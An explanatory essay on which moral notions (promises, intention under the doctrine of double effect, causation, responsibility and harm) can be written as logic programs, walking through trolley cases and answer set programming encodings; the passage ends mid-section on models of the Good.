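# Which features of moral situations can be written in logic programs

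## Logic programs, and what it means to capture a moral notion

Logic programming is a style of programming in which the programmer describes a situation with facts and if-then rules, and an inference engine derives the conclusions. It came out of research on automated theorem proving in the early 1970s, and its best-known language is Prolog. Since the 2000s, researchers in machine ethics, the study of how a computer might make or assess moral decisions, have used logic programs to write down moral notions such as harm, intention, duty and consent. Some of these notions are quite easy to write as rules, but others only seem to be, because the programmer has settled the hard part beforehand and typed in the answer.

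Logic programs are usually expected to suit morality because moral rules have exceptions. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2020) describes ethical rules as default rules, which are rules that allow exceptions. Classical logic handles such rules badly because a conclusion, once proved, stays proved whatever one learns later. Logic programs with negation are nonmonotonic, meaning that a new fact can remove an earlier conclusion. The example of a promise that binds unless there is an emergency shows how this works and introduces most of the techniques that moral programs use.

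### A promise as a program

Ana has promised Ben to meet him at noon. The program needs two lines:

```
promised(ana, ben, meet).
owes(X, Y, A) ← promised(X, Y, A), not emergency(X).
```

The line about Ana is a fact, true without conditions. The line with the arrow is a rule of the form "H is true if B is true". It means X owes Y the act A if X promised Y to do A and there is no emergency for X. Capital letters are variables that can stand for anyone or anything, so the same rule covers every promise added to the program later. Commas mean "and".

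A rule of this kind is a description, not an instruction, so ideally the order of the lines should make no difference. Eiter, Ianni and Krennwallner (2009), in *Answer Set Programming*, point out that Prolog falls short of this ideal because swapping two conditions inside a rule can make the engine search forever. Their primer introduces answer set programming (ASP), a family of languages that is somewhat slower than Prolog but in which a program's meaning does not depend on order. Much of the recent work on moral notions uses ASP.

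The word "not" in the rule is default negation. The condition "not emergency(X)" holds when the program offers no way to derive an emergency for X. Nothing in the two lines yields one for Ana, so the engine concludes that she owes Ben the meeting. Now suppose that on her way she comes across Carl, who is hurt:

```
near(ana, carl).
injured(carl).
emergency(X) ← near(X, Y), injured(Y).
```

The engine can now derive emergency(ana), and the conclusion that Ana owes Ben the meeting disappears. Nobody had to edit the rule about promises.

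Default negation treats a statement as false whenever the program cannot derive it, which is not always what one wants. ASP therefore also has strong negation, written with a minus sign, so that "-emergency(ana)" holds only when the program can derive that there is no emergency. Suppose Ana, a doctor on call, wants to switch off her phone at lunch. A rule that permits this under "not emergency(ana)" lets her do so whenever no news has arrived, while one that demands "-emergency(ana)" requires somebody to have checked. The programmer's choice of negation therefore determines who bears the risk of not knowing.

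Strong negation also allows two kinds of exception. *Controlled Natural Languages and Default Reasoning* (2019) distinguishes weak exceptions, which merely stop a default from applying, from strong exceptions, which establish the opposite conclusion. Carl's injury is a weak exception. The program stops concluding that Ana owes Ben the meeting, but it does not conclude that she owes him nothing. If Ben rings to say that she need not come, a strong exception seems the better model:

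```
-owes(X, Y, A) ← promised(X, Y, A), released(Y, X, A).
owes(X, Y, A)  ← promised(X, Y, A), not emergency(X),
                 not -owes(X, Y, A).
```

The extra condition at the end of the promise rule prevents a contradiction. Without it, the program would derive that Ana both owes and does not owe the meeting on the same day.

So far each program has had one set of conclusions. A program with default negation can have several or none, so we need to define what counts as a solution. In 1988 the logicians Michael Gelfond and Vladimir Lifschitz defined a solution, or answer set, as a set of conclusions that passes a certain test. *Can LLMs Solve ASP Problems?* (2025) gives the test in the following form. To test a guessed set S, we delete every rule that contains "not p" for some p in S, then remove all the remaining "not" conditions. The resulting program contains no default negation,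 and its consequences are easy to compute. If they are exactly S, then S is an answer set.

In the original two-line program, before Carl appears, the guess {promised, owes} contains no emergency, so we delete the condition "not emergency" from the rule. The rule then yields "owes", and the guess passes. The guess {promised, emergency} fails because it removes the promise rule, and the remaining program yields only "promised". Nothing in the program supports the emergency, so merely assuming one does not release Ana from her promise.

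Circular support does not count either. In *How Rules Represent Causal Knowledge*, Rückschloß and Weitkämper (2025) give the example of two neighbouring houses, each of which catches fire if the other burns. If nothing else starts a fire, a state in which both houses burn satisfies both rules but is not an answer set, because each fire has only the other to support it.

Programmers use the possibility of several answer sets to lay out a choice:

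```
goes  ← not stays.
stays ← not goes.
```

This pair has two answer sets, one in which Ana goes to Ben and one in which she stays with Carl. Integrity constraints then remove the unacceptable ones. A constraint is a rule whose conclusion is "false", and it excludes every answer set in which all its conditions hold:

```
false ← owes(ana, ben, meet), not goes.
false ← emergency(ana), not stays.
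```

On an ordinary day the promise holds, and the only answer set left is the one in which Ana goes; when Carl is lying hurt, it is the one in which she stays. A solution may break a weak constraint, but doing so adds a stated penalty, and the solver looks for the solution with the lowest total penalty. Penalties can also have priorities. Lecture slides from TU Dresden give the example of buying a computer, where a low price matters more than a large hard disk, so no amount of extra storage can make up for a higher price. Weak constraints with priorities are therefore a natural choice for modelling a conflict of duties.

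Abduction runs the rules in the other direction. It starts from something observed or wanted and looks for assumptions that would make it true. At noon Ben is alone in the café. If the program has rules that Ana is absent if she forgot or if she is helping somebody, there are two explanations. If it also has the fact that Ben reminded her an hour ago and a constraint that people do not forget what they have just heard, only the second explanation remains. The assumptions the engine can make, called abducibles, can also be actions. If the goal is that Carl gets help, Ana may call an ambulance or drive him to hospital herself, and a constraint can exclude driving if she has been drinking. *From Logic Programming to Machine Ethics*, by Saptawijaya and Pereira, uses abduction this way for moral dilemmas, with the available actions as abducibles and the moral considerations expressed as constraints.

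### Time, interventions and counterfactuals

Promises last, and the program above has no clock. The event calculus, which Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot introduced in 1986, adds one. Its simplest version in ASP, as *Question Answering with LLMs and Learning from Answer Sets* (2025) sets it out, comes down to two rules:

```
holds(F, T+1) ← initiated(F, T).
holds(F, T+1) ← holds(F, T), not terminated(F, T).
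```

Here F is a condition that can change over time and T is a moment. A condition holds at the next moment if something has just started it, or if it held already and nothing has ended it. Default negation means the programmer does not have to list all the events that leave a promise unaffected.

*A mechanism for discovering semantic relationships among agent communication protocols* (2024) treats commitments between pieces of software as conditions of this sort. A message starts a commitment, which ends when the party who owes something brings about what they owe. Ana's promise works the same way. She makes it at nine, it holds from ten, and it ends when she meets Ben at twelve.

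What does Carl's injury at eleven do to it? There are at least two encodings. The emergency might terminate the promise, in which case Ana owes Ben nothing at twelve even if the ambulance came at half past eleven. Or the promise might continue in the background while the program works out at each moment what Ana owes:

```
owes(X, Y, A, T) ← holds(promise(X, Y, A), T),
                   not holds(emergency(X), T).
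```

On this version the emergency suspends the promise, which binds again as soon as the emergency is over. Most people would probably say promises work this way, though one can think of exceptions. The event calculus can express both readings but provides no basis for choosing between them.

An intervention sets a condition true or false regardless of its usual causes. Rückschloß and Weitkämper give the example of a sprinkler that a sensor turns on in sunny weather. Anyone who sees it running can infer that the sun is out, unless they switched it on by hand. The road beside it gets wet either way. To model switching it on by hand, they delete every rule that concludes "the sprinkler is on" and add that statement as a fact. To force a condition to be false, they delete the rules for it and add nothing.

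A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if a past event had gone differently, such as "if Carl had not been hurt, Ana would have come". To check this claim, the engine keeps the rest of the story fixed, makes Carl's injury false by an intervention and computes the consequences. Without the injury there is no emergency, so the promise binds again and Ana goes to the café. The claim is therefore true in the program. The full procedure matters most for deciding whether a harm was a means to an end, and is described in the section on that subject.

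### Two trolley cases

Moral programmers took most of their shared test examples from the trolley problem, which goes back to a 1967 article by the philosopher Philippa Foot. A trolley is running towards five people on the track. Its conductor has fainted, and the banks are too steep for the five to get away in time. The two cases below are the versions used in *Modelling Morality with Prospective Logic* (Pereira and Saptawijaya, 2007).

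In *Bystander*, Hank is standing next to a switch that would turn the trolley onto a parallel side track, where a man is standing with his back turned. If Hank throws the switch, the man dies and the five live. If he does nothing, the five die.

In *Footbridge*, Ian is on a bridge over the track, next to a heavy man. If Ian shoves the man off, his body will stop the trolley. The man will die and the five will live. If Ian does nothing, the five will die.

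Most people who answer such questions in experiments judge that Hank may throw the switch and that Ian may not shove the man. They often have trouble naming the rule behind their answers, but the answers agree with the doctrine of double effect. This is the view that harm may be permissible as a foreseen side effect of pursuing a good end, but not if the same harm is intended, either as an end in itself or as a means to the good end. The man on the side track plays no part in saving the five, who would be just as safe if the track were empty. On the footbridge, the five can be saved only by using the man's body.

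The pair is useful to a programmer because both cases involve the same choice between one death and five. A program that only compares totals must give them the same verdict. If a program gives them different verdicts, it must be using something other than the totals, and the programmer can look for what that is.

### Where the question comes from

Luís Moniz Pereira, of the Universidade Nova de Lisboa, and Ari Saptawijaya, of the Universitas Indonesia, have worked on such programs since the mid-2000s. Their 2016 book on the subject includes the chapter *Significant moral facets amenable to logic programming*, which asks which parts of morality suit the method. They searched moral philosophy and psychology for viewpoints "close to LP-based reasoning" (LP is logic programming) and settled on three.

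The three topics considered here are moral permissibility, the dual-process model and counterfactual thinking. Moral permissibility includes the doctrine of double effect and Frances Kamm's refinement of it, the doctrine of triple effect, which distinguishes acting so that a harm occurs from acting because it will occur. It also includes T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, in which people justify their actions to one another by appealing to principles and the exceptions those principles allow. The dual-process model is the psychological theory that moral judgement comes from a fast, intuitive system and a slow, deliberate one.

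Logic programming attracted these researchers because its existing tools looked like things that philosophers or psychologists had described. Judging permissibility requires a list of possible actions and a way to exclude some of them, which abduction and integrity constraints provide. If several permitted actions remain, a preference rule can compare their outcomes. Scanlon's exceptions resemble the exceptions to a default rule, and a program can take in new information that defeats an earlier justification. Counterfactuals can be used to test whether a harm was a means to an end.

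Saptawijaya and Pereira want to show that logic programs can express these viewpoints and that the results agree with those in the literature. They write that they don't mean to defend the viewpoints or resolve the dilemmas, on which philosophers themselves disagree. This aim is reasonable, but it limits what a successful program can prove. If the program returns the verdict that the doctrine of double effect gives for Footbridge, that is evidence about the encoding but not for the doctrine.

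Saptawijaya and Pereira looked for moral viewpoints that were close to logic programming and found that it suited them. That is a sensible way to begin a research programme, but it gives little evidence about notions that nobody picked for their fit, such as consent or cruelty. They concede that their work touches only a few moral issues. Going further requires taking the notions one at a time, including the awkward ones, and having a standard for success.

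### Stipulated and derived features

Whether a program captures a moral notion depends on where its moral content comes from. Matching the accepted verdict is too weak a standard, since the one-line program "impermissible(shove)" would match it on Footbridge.

A moral feature is *stipulated* when the programmer writes it in for the case at hand, and *derived* when the program infers it, by general rules, from facts that have no moral content of their own. Whoever describes the case must supply those facts. In Ana's program, the exception to her promise would have been stipulated if the programmer had typed in "emergency(ana)". Instead, the program derives it using the rule about being near an injured person. Somebody still has to report that Carl is injured, and this may also involve a judgement, because a grazed knee is an injury but hardly an emergency. A later section discusses how to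 get from a described case to its facts.

The 2007 trolley programs show why the distinction is needed. In Footbridge, shoving X puts X on the track, and a heavy object on the track stops the trolley. The program continues, in slightly adapted notation:

```
kill(1) ← human(X), on_track(X).
end(save_men, i_kill(N)) ← human(X), stop_train(X), kill(N).
intentional_killing ← end(save_men, i_kill(N)).
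false ← intentional_killing.
```

The label "i_kill" stands for intentional killing, and the final line forbids it. The Bystander program has a different line in the corresponding place:

```
end(save_men, ni_kill(N)) ← redirect_train, kill(N).
```

Here "ni_kill" stands for killing without intention. When Pereira and Saptawijaya ran the Bystander program, both of Hank's options passed the constraint. A preference rule then compared five deaths with one and kept the option of throwing the switch. In Footbridge, the constraint excluded shoving the man. When they added a heavy rock beside him on the bridge, the program selected the option of shoving the rock. Across the six trolley cases they modelled, the program's verdicts matched most people's.

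Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2015) objected in *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming* that the programmer in effect tells the program whether each outcome fits the ethical rule, by choosing to write "i_kill" in one place and "ni_kill" in another. Nothing in the conditions "human(X), stop_train(X), kill(N)" marks the killing as intentional, they argued, and the same conditions could equally describe an unintentional one. Each new case therefore needs a new program. The program also lacks a general causal link between actions and their consequences, so one cannot ask what an agent is responsible for. They repeated the objection in *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles* (2017), criticizing "action-specific statements" that take the place of moral understanding.

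This is slightly unfair to the original program, whose condition "stop_train(X)", with X a human being, does record that a person's body stopped the trolley. The doctrine of double effect depends on that fact, but no general rule in the program uses it. If the two labels are exchanged, both programs still run, but the constraint now forbids Hank to throw the switch and allows Ian's shove, which then wins the comparison because one death is fewer than five. No other line conflicts with the exchange, because no other line concerns intention. Although "intentional_killing" is formally the conclusion of a rule, that rule only renames a label the programmer chose by hand. A feature is derived only if the chain of rules behind it ends in non-moral facts alone.

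So these programs derive some features and stipulate others. The program derives that the man ends up on the track, that the trolley stops and that one person dies, but intentional killing, the notion it was meant to capture, is stipulated.

Berreby and colleagues propose separating a model of the world, which contains no ethics, from a layer of ethical rules on top. The model, written in a version of the event calculus, records where the people and the trolley are and what each event causes or prevents. The ethical layer is the same for every case. One of its rules makes an action impermissible if the action causes an undesirable event that prevents another undesirable event. Pushing the onlooker off the bridge causes the trolley to hit him, and that collision prevents the collision with the five, so the rule applies. Throwing the switch prevents the collision with the five directly, and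 the death on the side track prevents nothing, so the rule does not apply. When they gave the program a single scene with both the switch and the bridge and required it to choose one of the two actions, it returned one answer set, in which the agent throws the switch, even though no line in the program labels either killing as intended.

The program now derives the fact that the harm is a means, which is progress. But it counts an event as undesirable if the event violates a right, and the programmer still has to stipulate which conditions are rights. The stipulations are now in a list of values that applies to every case, rather than attached to individual actions. This is much better, since anyone can read the list, dispute it and change it once for all cases.

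Recent programs show the same division. In *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts*, Icard, Bourgne and colleagues (2026) built an ASP program that assesses lies and tested it on Sartre's story *The Wall*. Fascist interrogators demand that the prisoner Pablo reveal where his comrade Ramon is hiding. Pablo believes that Ramon is at his family's house and answers "the cemetery" to mislead them, but by bad luck Ramon is there. The program compares Pablo's answer with a list of his beliefs and a list of facts, and derives that he spoke dishonestly but said something true. Neither comparison involves anything moral. Icard and colleagues typed in the fact that the interrogators are murderers, as well as the moral values of the outcomes, −4 for a killing and −3 for a lesser harm.

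One variant by Icard and colleagues shows how much the verdict can depend on the typed-in fact. One of the moral theories in the program, after the French writer Benjamin Constant, excuses a lie to somebody who does not deserve the truth, and the murderer label triggers the excuse. In the variant, a friend of Pablo's who has a private motive to kill Ramon asks the question. They delete the label but keep the rules by which the friend would kill Ramon if he found him. The theory now forbids the lie it permitted before, although the danger to Ramon is the same. They also encode a version of the theory that excuses a lie when honesty would have led to worse consequences. That version still permits the lie to the friend, because its exception depends on a killing that the program derives, not on a description of the person asking.

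## Harm and its causes

Saying that Hank harmed the man on the side track means that throwing the switch caused the man's death and that dying was a harm to him. Weighing his death against five others also requires knowing how large the harm was. The difference between these questions is easy to miss in trolley cases, because death is so plainly a large harm. It is clearer when a customer leaves a waiter no tip. The customer's choice makes the waiter poorer, but as Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) point out in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, whether the customer has harmed him seems to depend on the country. Waiters in the United States count on tips as part of their income, while in parts of Europe nobody expects one.

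Logic programs can work out a good deal about causes from general rules, but for harm and its size they depend much more on what someone has entered by hand.

### Four models

In 2017, Berreby and colleagues developed their separation of the world from ethics into a framework of four models, two that describe the world and two that evaluate it.

The *action model* simulates the situation. For Bystander, the programmer lists the conditions that can change, such as where the trolley is, and states which of them hold at the start. The programmer also gives each event preconditions and effects. An action occurs if its preconditions hold and somebody performs it, while an automatic event occurs as soon as its preconditions hold. Throwing the switch is an action that puts the trolley on the side track. The collision is an automatic event whose preconditions are that the trolley and a man are both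 on the side track. Running the model produces a record of what happens and what holds at each moment.

The *causal model* works out from that record what led to what. It has three rules (the originals also carry a label for the simulation):

```
cons(E, T, F)    ← occurs(E, T), effect(E, F), holds(F, T+1).
cons(F, T, E)    ← occurs(E, T), prec(F, E), holds(F, T).
cons(E1, T1, E3) ← cons(E1, T1, C), cons(C, T2, E3),
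                   event(E1), event(E3), T2 > T1.
```

The top rule makes a condition F a consequence of an event E if F is among E's effects and holds a moment later. The middle rule makes an event a consequence of every precondition that held when it occurred. The bottom rule joins these links into chains that begin and end with events. For example, Hank throws the switch at time 0, so the trolley is on the side track at time 1. The trolley's position is a precondition of the collision that follows, so the program derives that the collision is a consequence of Hank's act, even though no line the programmer wrote mentions both.

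The *model of the Good* labels events as good or bad and gives them weights. The *model of the Right* combines those labels with the causal record to sort actions into permissible and impermissible ones. Berreby and colleagues wrote eight versions of the model of the Right. One forbids any action that causes a death. Another, act utilitarianism, forbids an action if some other available action has better consequences overall. Since the models are separate, one can change the moral theory without changing the description of the trolley case.

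Programs without a causal model need a shortcut to connect an act to a harm. Some list the death as a direct effect of throwing the switch, which makes Hank's act look like shooting somebody. Others compare the world before and after the act and attribute the whole difference to the agent. *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues, 2022) gives a case where this comparison produces the wrong result. A hitman shoots one of the people on the track before the trolley is diverted. The person was alive before and is dead after, so the program attributes the death to whoever was at the switch.

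### Omissions, prevention and help

If Hank does nothing, five people die, and a program that traces outcomes only to actions cannot trace their deaths to anyone. *Event-Based and Scenario-Based Causality for Computational Ethics* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2018) therefore treats an omission as an event tied to a particular action. Hank omits to throw the switch at a given moment if he could have thrown it then and did not. The omission changes nothing in the simulated world, but for causal purposes its effects are the opposite of the action's. Throwing the switch takes the trolley off the main track, so omitting to throw it has the causal effect that the trolley is still on that track. The program then builds the chain to the five deaths as before.

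This gives a sensible answer about Hank, but it also gives many unwanted answers. Suppose Ben has promised to water a neighbour's plants and doesn't, and the plants die. Everyone else whom the program lists as able to get to the tap also failed to water them, and the rules connect each of these people to the dead plants in the same way as Ben. His promise sets him apart, but a causal model that contains no ethics cannot represent it. The programmer can keep the list of culprits short by listing few possible actions, but then the programmer is partly choosing the culprits.

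The 2018 framework distinguishes four causal relations by whether the first event supplies or removes the preconditions of the second, and whether the second would happen by itself or needs somebody to choose it.

| | The second event is automatic | The second event is somebody's choice |
|---|---|---|
| The first event supplies a precondition | causes | enables |
| The first event removes a precondition | prevents | excludes |

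If John hits Sam, John causes the injury. If John tells Pat where Sam is and Pat hits Sam, John enables Pat's action and Pat causes the injury.

Prevention is harder to encode than causation because the prevented event never appears in the record. Berreby and colleagues say that an event prevents a collision if it removes one of the collision's preconditions, all the other preconditions hold, and the collision does not occur. Without the requirement about the other preconditions, braking on an empty road would count as preventing a collision.

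Legal philosophers disagree about whether John is also a cause of Sam's injury. Michael Moore, H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré deny that a person who merely enables somebody else's wrong causes it, while John Gardner thinks that an accomplice does cause it. In the basic version of the program, only the relation "causes" carries along a chain, so the program links John to Pat's choice but not to the injury. Berreby and colleagues show that one more rule is enough to encode Gardner's view: whoever enables a choice causes whatever that choice causes. The rule works for any case, but the programmer has to decide whether to include it, and the facts about John, Pat and Sam don't help with that decision.

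A related dispute is whether someone who stops a prevention causes the harm that follows. Ana might cut the rope that is holding a climber, or she might stop Ben from throwing a rope to a climber who is losing his grip. Skow (2023) argues in *Two Concepts of Double Prevention* that interrupting a prevention already under way is causation, and that blocking one before it has begun is not. The 2018 rules happen to give the same result, provided the programmer makes "no rope is holding him" a precondition of the fall. Cutting the rope brings that condition about, so the causal chain runs from Ana to the fall. In the second case the condition already held, so the chain from Ana ends when she excludes Ben's throw. Most people would probably still hold her responsible for the death. If Skow is right, a program that assigns responsibility will need a basis for it besides causation.

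### When a second cause is waiting

Under what lawyers call the but-for test, an event causes an outcome only if the outcome would not have happened without it. The test fails in cases that philosophers call preemption, where one cause acts before another that would have produced the same result. In an example by the philosopher Ben Bradley, which Beckers and colleagues discuss, Batman drops dead of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him if his heart had not failed, so the but-for test wrongly implies that the heart attack did not cause his death.

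Sarmiento and colleagues use a less fanciful example. A village takes its drinking water from a river that flows out of a lake, and its treatment plant fails if pollution in the lake reaches a certain threshold. A factory that makes loudspeakers starts production, and its waste water brings the lake to the threshold. A few hours later, a factory that makes life-saving medicines starts up too. Its waste treatment is broken, so its waste alone would have polluted the lake enough to make the plant fail. The village loses its water, but it would have lost it even if only one of the factories had been running, so by the but-for test neither factory caused the loss.

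They replace the but-for test with one that the legal scholar Richard Wright proposed in the 1980s. On Wright's test, a condition is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. (The initials of "necessary element of a sufficient set" give it the name NESS test.) The important step in the program, slightly simplified, is this rule:

```
initiated(E, F, T) ← occurs(E, T), effect(E, F), not holds(F, T).
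```

An event initiates a condition only if the condition did not already hold. The loudspeaker factory's waste raises the lake's pollution to the threshold, which causes the treatment plant to fail and the taps to run dry. When the medicine factory's waste arrives, the lake is already too polluted for the plant, so the second discharge initiates nothing that matters to the village, and no causal chain connects it to the loss. If the two factories start at the same moment, the program derives that both are causes, which is what most people would say.

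Unlike the but-for test, the rules of Berreby and colleagues identify the loudspeaker factory as a cause, because they follow the chain of events that actually took place. But their top rule doesn't require the effect to be new. The lake is polluted after the medicine factory's discharge, so the rule wrongly counts the pollution as a consequence of that discharge too. Berreby and colleagues assume that a well-written action does not bring about what is already the case, and they leave preemption to later work. Sarmiento and colleagues handle preemption and prove that, for conditions written in a standard logical form, their program derives exactly the causes that their definition picks out. They leave prevention to later work, so no single program here handles everything in this part of the section.

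Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed another well-known way to deal with preemption, which Beckers and colleagues use. It holds some of the actual facts fixed while removing the suspected cause. If we hold fixed that the cannonball did not kill Batman and remove the heart attack, he lives, so the heart attack caused his death. Sarmiento and colleagues object that the imagined situation could not arise, since a cannonball that hits a living man does kill him. They quote Halpern as admitting, of a similar case, that he is "sort of violating the way the world works". They also object that someone has to choose which facts may be held fixed, and that such policy choices have no place in a factual inquiry.

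Their own method also depends on choices of this kind, because its results vary with how the programmer describes the case. Sarmiento, Bourgne and Ganascia (2025) show this in *Formalising Overdetermination in a Labelled Transition System*, which classifies cases where either of two causes would have been enough. A boat has to stop because bridge A has collapsed into the river. Bridge B, a little further on, collapsed some time after A and also blocks the river. If the program has a single condition, "the river is blocked", then under the rule above only the collapse of A initiates it, so that collapse is the only cause of the boat's stopping. If the programmer instead writes two conditions, "blocked at A" and "blocked at B", either of which is enough to stop a boat, then each collapse initiates its own condition and both are causes.

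Both descriptions are true, and a programmer choosing between them wouldn't naturally think about blame. But if a different engineer had neglected each bridge, the choice would determine whether one or both of them had caused the delay. The program rightly derives its causal chains from facts without moral content, but how the programmer divides up those facts can determine who is on the chain.

### Degrees of responsibility

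Two people may both cause an outcome without being equally responsible for it. Wright separated causation from responsibility in his account of how a court decides liability for an injury. The court asks whether the defendant's conduct was of a kind that can make a person liable, whether it contributed to the injury, and whether other causes reduce or remove the liability. He thought only the question about contribution was purely factual.

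Berreby and colleagues offer four tests that bear on the degree of responsibility. The program starts from a causal relation it has already found, generates alternative versions of the story, and checks the outcome in each:

- *Counterfactual validity*: the outcome disappears if this one choice is reversed and everyone else's choices stay as they were, as far as possible.
- *Cruciality*: the outcome could not have come about without this choice, whatever else people did.
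- *Extrinsic necessity*: without this choice the outcome would have come about whatever people did.
- *Elicited necessity*: once somebody had made this choice, nobody could have stopped the outcome.

Extrinsic necessity tends to lower responsibility, and the other three tend to raise it. For example, suppose a cook lights an oven and leaves, knowing that nobody else can get into the kitchen, and a fire starts. This is elicited necessity, and it looks much worse than leaving the oven on for a baker who is due on the next shift but never turns up.

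The tests can give conflicting indications of responsibility. The decision to start the loudspeaker factory fails both counterfactual validity and cruciality, because the medicine factory would still have started and the village would still have lost its water. But the loss was not extrinsically necessary, since both factories could have stayed shut, and once the loudspeaker factory had started, nothing could save the water supply (unless the programmer has listed some action that would). So two of the features that raise responsibility are missing, one is present, and the one that lowers it is missing. The program has no rule that combines these four results to determine how responsible the factory's manager is, and Berreby and colleagues say that they are providing material for definitions of responsibility rather than a definition.

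Still, the formal tests can draw finer distinctions than ordinary talk. A driver hits a pedestrian who is running across a motorway, and the next car would have hit him if this one had missed. A gangster commits a murder on his boss's orders and pleads that another member of the gang would have done it otherwise. Berreby and colleagues discuss both cases under extrinsic necessity, and remark that the excuse seems much weaker for the gangster. Their formal definition already separates the cases, because it requires the outcome to follow whatever anybody chooses. The murder doesn't meet this requirement, since the other gangsters could all have refused. The motorway collision does, if the next driver would have had no time to brake.

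In 2004, Hana Chockler and Halpern proposed a numerical measure of responsibility. It gives a person responsibility 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before that person's choice decided the outcome. When a candidate wins by eleven votes to nil, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote was decisive, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. When she wins by six to five, each of the six who voted for her has responsibility 1. The measure works well for votes, but it doesn't account for what people knew or intended, which matters a great deal to blame and is discussed in a later section.

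### Worse off than what?

A program that identifies causes correctly must still determine which effects are harms. The most widely held view among philosophers is the counterfactual comparative account, on which an act harms a person if she would have been better off had it not occurred. This is easy to encode because the program can already compute what would have happened otherwise. It only needs a number for how well off the person is in each outcome.

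Preemption is also a problem for the counterfactual account of harm. Batman would have died even without the heart attack, so on this account the heart attack did not harm him. A better definition of causation can handle this case, but not cases where an act merely fails to make someone better off. Suppose Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs and decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so on this account Batman has harmed him. Because of such difficulties, Bradley called the notion of harm a "Frankensteinian jumble" and proposed replacing it.

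Beckers and colleagues propose a baseline instead, which they call a default utility. An act harms a person if it causes an outcome that is worse for her than the baseline, and also worse than the outcome with which the causal claim compares it. They state this in the language of causal models, but a logic program can express it in one rule:

```
harms(A, P) ← caused(A, O, B), utility(P, O, U), utility(P, B, V),
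              baseline(P, D), U < D, U < V.
```

Here "caused(A, O, B)" means that act A, rather than some alternative to it, caused outcome O rather than outcome B. If Robin had no reason to expect golf clubs, his baseline is having none. Batman's decision doesn't leave him below that baseline, so it doesn't harm him. If Robin has been Batman's caddy for years and has received new clubs at the start of every season, his baseline could plausibly be receiving them, in which case Batman has harmed him. The same reasoning applies to the tip.

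The definition gives absurd results without the condition "U < V". For some diseases, the only treatment is surgery that gives temporary relief. A successful operation still leaves the patient worse off than the baseline of good health, but nobody would say that the surgeon has harmed her, because every alternative was worse.

An example shows how much a judgement of harm depends on the baseline. A self-driving car detects a stationary car in its path, eight seconds away. Its designers assume that a driver needs ten seconds to take control, so the car does not alert Bob, the person inside. It steers into the safety fence, and Bob is hurt. If it had carried on, he would have been hurt much more badly. Beckers and colleagues give hitting the stationary car a utility of 0, hitting the fence 0.5, and escaping unhurt 1.

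With a baseline of 1, the program concludes that the car harmed Bob, because he ended up below the baseline, at 0.5, and steering into the fence caused him to be at 0.5 rather than at 1. This causal claim depends on the method of holding facts fixed, in which one imagines that the car did not steer into the fence and, somehow, did not hit the stationary car either. If a court decides instead that the fair baseline is the best result the car could have achieved by itself once the obstacle appeared, the baseline is 0.5. Bob is not below it, so the car did not harm him, even though the road, the car and the injury are the same.

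The verdict also depends on which options the programmer lists. Bob says that if the car had alerted him, he would have swerved around the obstacle and escaped unhurt. If the programmer believes him and adds alerting as a third option, the verdict under the counterfactual account changes. The verdict under the account with a baseline of 1 becomes more severe, because the harm to Bob is strict when alerting is the alternative. Beckers and colleagues call a harm strict if the alternative would not in fact have led to something worse.

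| Options in the program | Baseline | Counterfactual account | Account with a baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fence, or carry on | 1 | No harm | Harm, but not strict |
| Fence, or carry on | 0.5 | No harm | No harm |
| Fence, carry on, or alert Bob | 1 | Harm | Strict harm |
| Fence, carry on, or alert Bob | 0.5 | Harm | No harm |

Beckers and colleagues regard this flexibility as an advantage. People who disagree about whether euthanasia harms a patient in great pain may agree about every fact and, under this definition, disagree only about the baseline. This makes the dispute clearer, but a programmer cannot use the definition to determine what counts as harm until somebody has chosen a baseline. Beckers and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general method for choosing one, and there may be no such method that avoids moral notions. Robin's baseline, for example, depends on what he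 was entitled to expect, and entitlement is itself a moral notion.

The definition also has at least one result that is hard to accept. A woman is forced to choose which of two children will live. Either choice leaves her equally badly off, so on the counterfactual account neither harms her. Beckers and colleagues' definition implies that her choice strictly harms her. They derive this by imagining that she chooses the other child while holding fixed that the first one lives, so that both survive, which the story rules out. She has certainly suffered a terrible harm, but it seems more natural to attribute it to whoever forced her to choose.

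Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, use a different baseline, which is what would have happened under a default action, such as giving no treatment. They measure harm as the expected loss of utility relative to that baseline, counting only the cases in which the person would have done better under the default. They total gains separately, as benefits, so gains do not cancel harms.

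They apply the measure of expected harm to a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover by themselves, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%, so its survival rate is the same. Doctors still prefer treatment 1, and the difference in expected harm explains why. Treatment 1 never kills anybody who would have lived without it, so its expected harm is 0. Half of the 20% killed by treatment 2 would have recovered untreated, so its expected harm is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Treatment 2's expected benefit is also higher by 0.1 (0.4 against 0.3), which offsets the extra harm in the survival rate.

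This explains the doctors' preference only when the default is no treatment. If treatment 2 becomes standard practice and the programmer makes it the default, its harm score is 0, because the default does no harm by definition. Treatment 1 then harms anyone who dies under it but would have lived under treatment 2. If the two treatments fail independently, that is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 of patients. A doctor using the program to minimize harm would therefore choose treatment 2, even though it kills a fifth of her patients.

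Beckers and colleagues raise a related objection. Suppose a doctor follows the guidelines and prescribes the usual drug, and the patient has a rare allergic reaction much worse than the original illness. They say the doctor clearly harmed the patient, but the measure gives no harm if following the guidelines is the default action. Richens and colleagues suggest comparing a medicine with a placebo, and a possibly negligent decision with standard clinical practice. One could therefore reply that the drug harmed the patient but the doctor's decision did not, which sounds about right. But the programmer then has to know in advance whether to ask the program about the drug or the decision.

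### From harms to totals

Most moral theories that compare outcomes need to know how much each harm counts. Berreby and colleagues start from a list of rights or a list of values. For rights, the model of the Good has two rules. In simplified notation, with N for the number of people involved, they come to this:

```
bad(Event, N, R)  ← right(R), involves(Event, N), violates(Event, R).
good(Event, N, R) ← right(R), involves(Event, N), not violates(Event, R).
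```

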